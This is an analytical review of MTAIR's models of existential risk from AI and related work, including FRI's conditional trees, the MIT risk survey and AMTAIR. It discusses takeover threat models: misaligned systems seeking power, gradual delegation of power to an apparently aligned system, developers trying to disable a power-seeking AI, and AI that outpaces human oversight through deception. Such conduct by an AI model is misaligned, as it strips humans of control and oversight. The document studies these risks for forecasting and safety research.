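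Martin, Englander and Chrisman thought a good model should allow for both views, but theirs contains only Carlsmith's. They suggested a shorter version with three questions: when AGI will arrive, how hard alignment is, and how likely a takeover is if AGI is misaligned. They also conceded that the six inputs are probably not independent. If the same facts would make someone more worried about several premises, the covariance is positive and the true mean is higher than the model's.

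Froolow's method does work for some questions. A 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord uses the same mathematics to study why humans have seen no aliens. They asked how likely it is that the galaxy contains no other civilisation humans could contact. The answer depends on the low end of the distribution, and more uncertainty puts more of the distribution there.

### Outside views and the workshop

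Carlsmith's premises form an "inside view", which reasons through the steps by which something might happen. An "outside view" compares the whole claim with similar claims from the past. In the 2023 model, users rate from 0 to 1 how strongly such comparisons support catastrophe. They also choose how much weight to give Carlsmith's inside view. The outside view's weight is fixed at 1, so a weight of 3 makes the inside view count three times as much.

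The comparisons support different conclusions. Humans displaced other species through intelligence, which suggests that more intelligent machines could displace humans. But detailed predictions of disaster have often failed, partly because forecasters underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster once warned. Long-range predictions about technology also have a poor record. The software can combine these considerations once a user has assigned weights to them, but it cannot determine the right weights.

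PIBBSS fellows who discussed the model at a workshop wanted to weight the inside and outside views equally, which would give the outside view more influence than it has by default. They also found several problems with the six steps. They thought $1 trillion in damage was an odd step on the way to some kinds of takeover, such as one in which an apparently aligned system gains power legally as people delegate more and more to it. The third premise, about the difficulty of alignment, leaves open whether aligned APS systems exist alongside misaligned ones and could help defend against them, so anyone estimating the later premises must average over very different scenarios. Several participants suggested splitting the third premise into the chance that someone builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one.

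They also thought that "advanced capabilities" was too vague, and preferred measurable skills, such as hacking or spreading propaganda. Most published forecasts concern AGI, but a system could match humans on many tasks and still lack the planning and strategic awareness that Carlsmith's argument requires. The participants therefore thought that forecasters could not easily convert a date for AGI into a date for APS systems. Finally, they pointed out that rapid social or technological change could lead to existential catastrophe without any AI system seeking power. The 2021 map covered some such cases under "loss of control", but the 2023 model does not.

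## How does MTAIR compare with other ways of mapping AI risk?

MTAIR was one of many attempts to organize the arguments about AI risk. Its 2021 map resembles other diagrams and reading guides of the time, while its 2023 model is closer to later efforts to produce numerical estimates.

| Approach | What it maps | Who supplies the judgements | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTAIR's 2021 map | Disputed claims and how they affect one another | The team, from the literature | A diagram without probabilities |
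| MTAIR's 2023 model | Carlsmith's six premises | Carlsmith, reviewers and the user | A probability of catastrophe |
| Reading guides | Research problems and writings about them | Usually one author | A list or tree of topics |
| Conditional trees | Future events that would change a forecast | Experts and skilled forecasters | Forecasting questions, ranked by usefulness |
| Taxonomies with surveys | Types of harm | A large panel of experts | Ratings for each type |
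| Models of a single harm | The steps that lead to it | Specialists in that harm | Expected damage and its main causes |
| AMTAIR | The argument in one text | A language model that reads the text | A network with probabilities |

### Guides to the literature

In April 2020 Jérémy Perret, later a member of MTAIR, published "Resources for AI Alignment Cartography", a post for people who wanted to map the field. Later that year, another guide on the Alignment Forum extended a tree that Paul Christiano had presented in a talk. The tree starts with the goal "make AI go well" and divides it into problems to solve, such as making AI competent, aligning it and coping with its effects on society. The guide added a branch for research that clarifies confused concepts, and placed alignment inside a wider problem called delegation, which includes cases where many people hand tasks to many AI systems.

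The boxes in this tree are tasks, whereas those in MTAIR's map are mostly disputed claims. Two researchers who disagree about whether advanced AI will act like an agent could both accept the tree. The tree helps a newcomer see where a paper fits, but not why one researcher works on a branch that another ignores. The guide's author recommended Cottier and Shah's 2019 diagram for that.

### Conditional trees

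The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, began with forecasts instead of arguments. It asked people which future events would change their minds about AI risk. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) arranged the answers in small diagrams. Each node is a possible event, and each link shows how much one event would raise or lower the probability of a later one. As in MTAIR's map, the earlier event need not cause the later one.

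The FRI team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The team defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The interviewees then named events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening and would shift their estimate significantly. The team turned these into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how either answer would change their forecast of extinction.

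One question was whether an "administrative disempowerment warning shot" would happen by 2030, meaning that AI systems do something like freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's population for over a year. The experts' average estimate of the probability of extinction was 17 per cent, which would rise to about 32 per cent if this happened and fall to about 14 per cent if it did not.

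McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by "value of information", meaning how much a forecaster expects the answer to change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent. One event would raise this to 50 per cent but has only a 1 per cent chance of happening, so the average change is 0.9 percentage points. Another event has a 40 per cent chance, and would raise the forecast to 8 per cent if it happened and lower it to 3 per cent if it did not. The average change is then 2.4 points, so the less dramatic event is more useful to ask about.

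For comparison, the team took ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The table lists the top five questions from each source and the share of uncertainty about extinction that superforecasters expected each answer to remove.

| From the interviews | Share | From the platforms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success of "superalignment" | 0.28% |
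| Administrative disempowerment | 3.55% | A long-running bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | Human–machine intelligence parity | 0.14% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in this comparison were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

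The comparison was fairly easy to win, because people on forecasting platforms often choose questions that matter in themselves rather than as signs of human extinction. Only eight people rated the questions, sometimes spending no more than a minute on each, and they were predicting how their own opinions would change. FRI can start checking those predictions in 2030. Even the best question would remove only about 6 per cent of the uncertainty, so no single warning sign is likely to settle the argument.

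FRI's method has two advantages over MTAIR's. Its researchers interviewed outside experts, which MTAIR had planned but is not known to have done, and its questions are about events that people can later check. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of these questions to public forecasting. But readers cannot learn what makes alignment hard from a question about whether aligned AGI exists by 2070, and MTAIR's map is much better for understanding such mechanisms.

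Ross Gruetzemacher, who had worked on expert elicitation for MTAIR, compared conditional trees with full Bayesian networks in 2022. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of answers at its "parents", the nodes with arrows pointing to it. The probability of a complete set of answers is the product

P(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = P(*X*₁ | parents of *X*₁) × … × P(*X*ₙ | parents of *X*ₙ).

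In a network, a node with three yes-or-no parents needs eight estimates, and each further parent doubles the number. FRI's interviewees, by contrast, learned the basics of conditional trees in about ten minutes. According to Meyer (2025), in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Gruetzemacher considered trees simpler and networks better at representing how events depend on one another. A diagram that Meyer reproduced from Gruetzemacher shows how to combine the two. The method starts with a network, removes the least relevant nodes and isolates the most important events as short trees. It then expands the best tree into a new network, adding background events such as growing trade between the United States and China.

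### Disagreements that a map may miss

MTAIR and FRI both assumed that people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about something more specific. FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives some reason to doubt this. It brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, partly to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Martin, Englander and Chrisman noted in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* that superforecasters and AI safety experts agreed on many numerical predictions about future AI but still disagreed about the risk after discussing it. The three suspected that the superforecasters generally distrusted abstract arguments for catastrophe.

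A person with that attitude might find every box on MTAIR's map plausible and still reject the conclusion. The 2023 model partly allows for this by letting users weigh Carlsmith's argument against outside views, but the 2021 map has no obvious place for it.

FRI followed the tournament with a smaller project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger of AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. FRI can check some of the tournament's shorter-range forecasts, and it discussed the first results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* MTAIR published no comparable set of scorable forecasts.

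### Lists of risks and reviews of evidence

The AI Risk Repository, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sorts risks into 24 types, including fraud, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and concentration of power. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi survey in which 272 experts rated these types. In a Delphi survey, experts usually answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing other people's.

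The experts judged that 18 of the 24 types had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if organisations took no further measures against AI risks. With practical, cost-effective measures, five stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent. The experts thought AI users and the public were most vulnerable. They held general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, most responsible for acting. MTAIR's work includes no similar assessment of who should act.

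These figures are not comparable with Carlsmith's 5 per cent, because in the MIT survey $100 billion in damage or a million deaths counts as a catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith's estimate is for a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The 24 probabilities also cannot be added together. If rival states rushed an AI system into use and someone then turned it into a weapon, the same disaster could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. Unlike a list of risk types, MTAIR's map can show competition as a cause of other dangers.

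The International AI Safety Report 2026 reviews evidence about general-purpose AI. Readers can use the report to check whether a claim on MTAIR's map has support, but the report does not combine such claims into one probability of catastrophe. MTAIR focused on risks from systems that did not yet exist, for which there was much less evidence.

### Many narrow estimates or one broad one?

Researchers outside MTAIR have also built numerical models of AI risk. TD_Pilditch used a Bayesian network and simulation to break down the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, relying mostly on published expert estimates. More recent models often cover a single harm, such as cyberattacks, whose individual steps specialists can judge.

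One such model starts from the hardest task an AI system can solve on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Experts estimate the chance that a given kind of attacker with access to such a system could carry out a given technique against a given target. The modellers combine these estimates with the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes and the damage from a success. In 2026 a critic argued that the modellers would get a better estimate by describing the AI system to cybersecurity experts and asking them directly how much damage it would do.

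The modellers replied that experts had told them narrow questions were easier to think about. A standard textbook on elicitation cites studies from the 1980s and 1990s that favour detailed questions, although the modellers acknowledged that these might not apply to their kind of model. They mainly argued that breaking the risk down shows where it comes from, and therefore which safeguards or tests deserve priority. Experts often interpreted even narrow questions differently, and the modellers worried that, if asked a broad question, each expert would picture a different scenario.

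The critic's main objection was that the breakdown might leave out something large. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attacks a year, 5 per cent succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI doubles the success rate, a model that holds the number of attacks fixed gives $200 million. But easier profits might attract three times as many attacks, raising the total to $600 million, or defenders might respond to the losses by improving their security, which would lower the total. The modellers agreed that treating the inputs as independent was a limitation. They could link the inputs mathematically, but experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link.

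The modellers and the critic also disagreed about what expert agreement means. The modellers found it easier to reach a consensus on narrow questions. The critic replied that experts who agree on every narrow question but not on the total must disagree with the model's structure, and that the consensus hides this disagreement. The modellers thought the experts might instead have imagined different scenarios when they estimated the total.

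Neither side had tested the two methods against each other. The modellers wanted to try both and use the broad estimate to correct the narrow ones, but they lacked the time and the money to pay experts. Combining the methods in this way seems best for MTAIR's subject too. A single direct estimate would not have revealed that Carlsmith's reviewers differed widely on timelines. But the 2023 model drew its six inputs independently and produced totals that no reviewer had given, which is the kind of error the critic had in mind. The modellers were using a more qualitative approach for loss of control over AI, the subject closest to MTAIR's.

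### AMTAIR: automating the work

Valentin Meyer tried to automate most of the manual work in MTAIR's method. Meyer's master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn a text into a Bayesian network.

Meyer explained the process in *AMTAIR*, a chapter of the thesis. The system first converts a paper or blog post into a standard format. A language model then lists the claims and works out which ones influence others. The software uses this structure to generate questions about the probabilities it needs, and a language model answers them from the text, turning phrases such as "very likely" into numbers. If the text gives no probability, the system uses the assumption that adds the least information, which for a lone yes-or-no question means 50 per cent. Finally, the software builds a network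 that users can explore on screen.

Meyer separated structure from probabilities because, in early attempts, some arrows pointed backwards, the numbers had no clear connection to the text, and different runs gave different networks. The later version turned Carlsmith's report into a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows.

To test the approach, two people independently made networks from a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. They agreed almost completely on the main nodes and arrows, but some of their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. Each person took four to six hours, while AMTAIR processed the paper in under two minutes.

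This is good evidence that careful readers can agree on the structure of an argument, but much weaker evidence of AMTAIR's accuracy. Meyer reported that the system found the main causal chain in Carlsmith's argument and gave probabilities within the range of human readings, but published no accuracy score. Meyer mentions 70–80 per cent structural accuracy only as a level at which the system could be useful.

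An error in Meyer's simplest example shows why the output needs checking. The example has three nodes: rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. Rain has a probability of 20 per cent, and the sprinkler runs 1 per cent of the time when it rains and 40 per cent when it does not. The sprinkler's overall probability should therefore be

0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.322, or 32.2 per cent.

The same method gives about 45 per cent for wet grass. Meyer's results table lists 32.2 per cent for the grass and 44.8 per cent for the sprinkler, so the two figures appear to be swapped. Meyer called the probabilities coherent partly because each pair added up to 1, but that check cannot detect a swap.

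In another example, Meyer estimated the effect of requiring a safety certificate before anyone deploys an AI system. Meyer assumed that this would cut the chance of deploying a misaligned system from 70 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent, and found that the risk of catastrophe fell from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. Because the overall risk is a product of probabilities, cutting one of them by about four-fifths cuts the overall risk by the same proportion, so the result mostly repeats the assumption about how well certificates work.

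### Meyer's criticisms of MTAIR

Meyer admired MTAIR's work but thought its manual method had serious limits. In *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer estimated that each model took 200 to 400 hours of expert work, including consulting experts and checking the result. AMTAIR takes two minutes but does neither of those things. No known MTAIR post gives a figure for the hours, but Meyer's criticism of the manual method is fair in general, since a team of sixteen never filled in the probabilities for its full map.

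Meyer also called MTAIR's models static, because updating them meant redoing most of the work. This is partly right, since changing the structure of the 2023 model takes a modeller, but users can change any of its six main probabilities with a slider.

The complaint that people needed Analytica and technical skill to use the models is weaker, because Martin, Englander and Chrisman put the 2023 model online, where anyone with a suitable browser could run it without installing anything. Building or extending a model was harder. The desktop software required Windows, and the 2023 model's roughly 150 objects exceeded the free edition's limit of 101, although people could still use that edition to run the model and change its inputs.

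Meyer's last criticism, that each model represented only one worldview, does not fit the 2023 model well, because users could combine their own estimates with those of several reviewers and with two kinds of outside view. But all the inside-view estimates used Carlsmith's six steps, so someone who rejected those steps would have needed a different model.

Some of Meyer's account of MTAIR is wrong or unsupported. Meyer wrote that the team collected probabilities through structured interviews with experts. No such interviews are known, and the reviewers' numbers in the 2023 model came from Open Philanthropy's written reviews. Meyer also dated diagrams of the 2023 model to 2021.

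The figures for Carlsmith's argument are wrong too. Meyer's main text gives the six premises probabilities of 80, 95, 40, 65, 50 and 65 per cent, which multiply to 6.4 per cent, not the stated 5 per cent. The footnotes have 65, 40, 70, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, for a total of 4.5 per cent. The footnote figures are closer to Carlsmith's, but they replace his 80 per cent for incentives to build and deploy the systems with 70 per cent for deploying misaligned ones.

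Better language models would probably make fewer extraction errors, and Meyer intended people to check the results. In *Discussion*, Meyer added that a failed extraction often reveals an ambiguity in the original text that human readers had overlooked. But AMTAIR starts with one author's argument. MTAIR tried to combine arguments from many authors who used the same words differently, and reading each text faster does not settle which concepts the combined map should use.

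### Tyler Cowen's challenge

MTAIR's map and summary report were already public in 2023, when the economist Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast *EconTalk* that people worried about AI had never produced a mathematical model of how the world was supposed to end. After about 20 years of serious discussion, he said, "there isn't a single model done". He contrasted this with COVID and climate change, where anyone can examine the models and researchers test them against data.

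A forum post, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, drew several replies, none of which mentioned MTAIR. One commenter had built a simple model in which alignment improves at first, then collapses when AI becomes better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing it. The commenter sent it to Cowen, who reportedly agreed that it was interesting but not real evidence. Another thought that any mathematical model would be a pretence of knowledge, because so little was known about future AI. A third pointed to Carlsmith's report but doubted that Cowen would like it.

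Sammy Martin later argued that MTAIR was plausibly such a model, because it set out the causal steps to catastrophe and made each depend on the ones before. Technical models could supply some of the probabilities for the early steps. For later steps, such as how people would respond to a dangerous AI, Martin thought it better to ask experts or run war games, as analysts do when assessing the chance of a war over Taiwan. COVID models had similarly combined equations for the spread of infection with much less certain judgements about how the public would behave.

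Another participant replied that Cowen probably wanted an economic model, which would describe the incentives of AI companies, regulators, criminals and the AI systems themselves, and predict what they would do. To an economist, probabilities collected from experts are survey results. By that definition, the 2023 model does not meet Cowen's challenge, because someone has to enter a number for the step from misaligned AI to catastrophe, which the model does not derive from anyone's behaviour. Cowen's claim that nobody had built any model was still too strong, since Carlsmith had published a numerical one that people could inspect and dispute.

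The exchange also suggests that few people knew about MTAIR. It had tried to do much of what Cowen was asking for, yet someone on a forum whose readers follow AI risk closely cited Carlsmith's work instead. Meyer's thesis is the only known work from 2025 or 2026 that builds directly on MTAIR.
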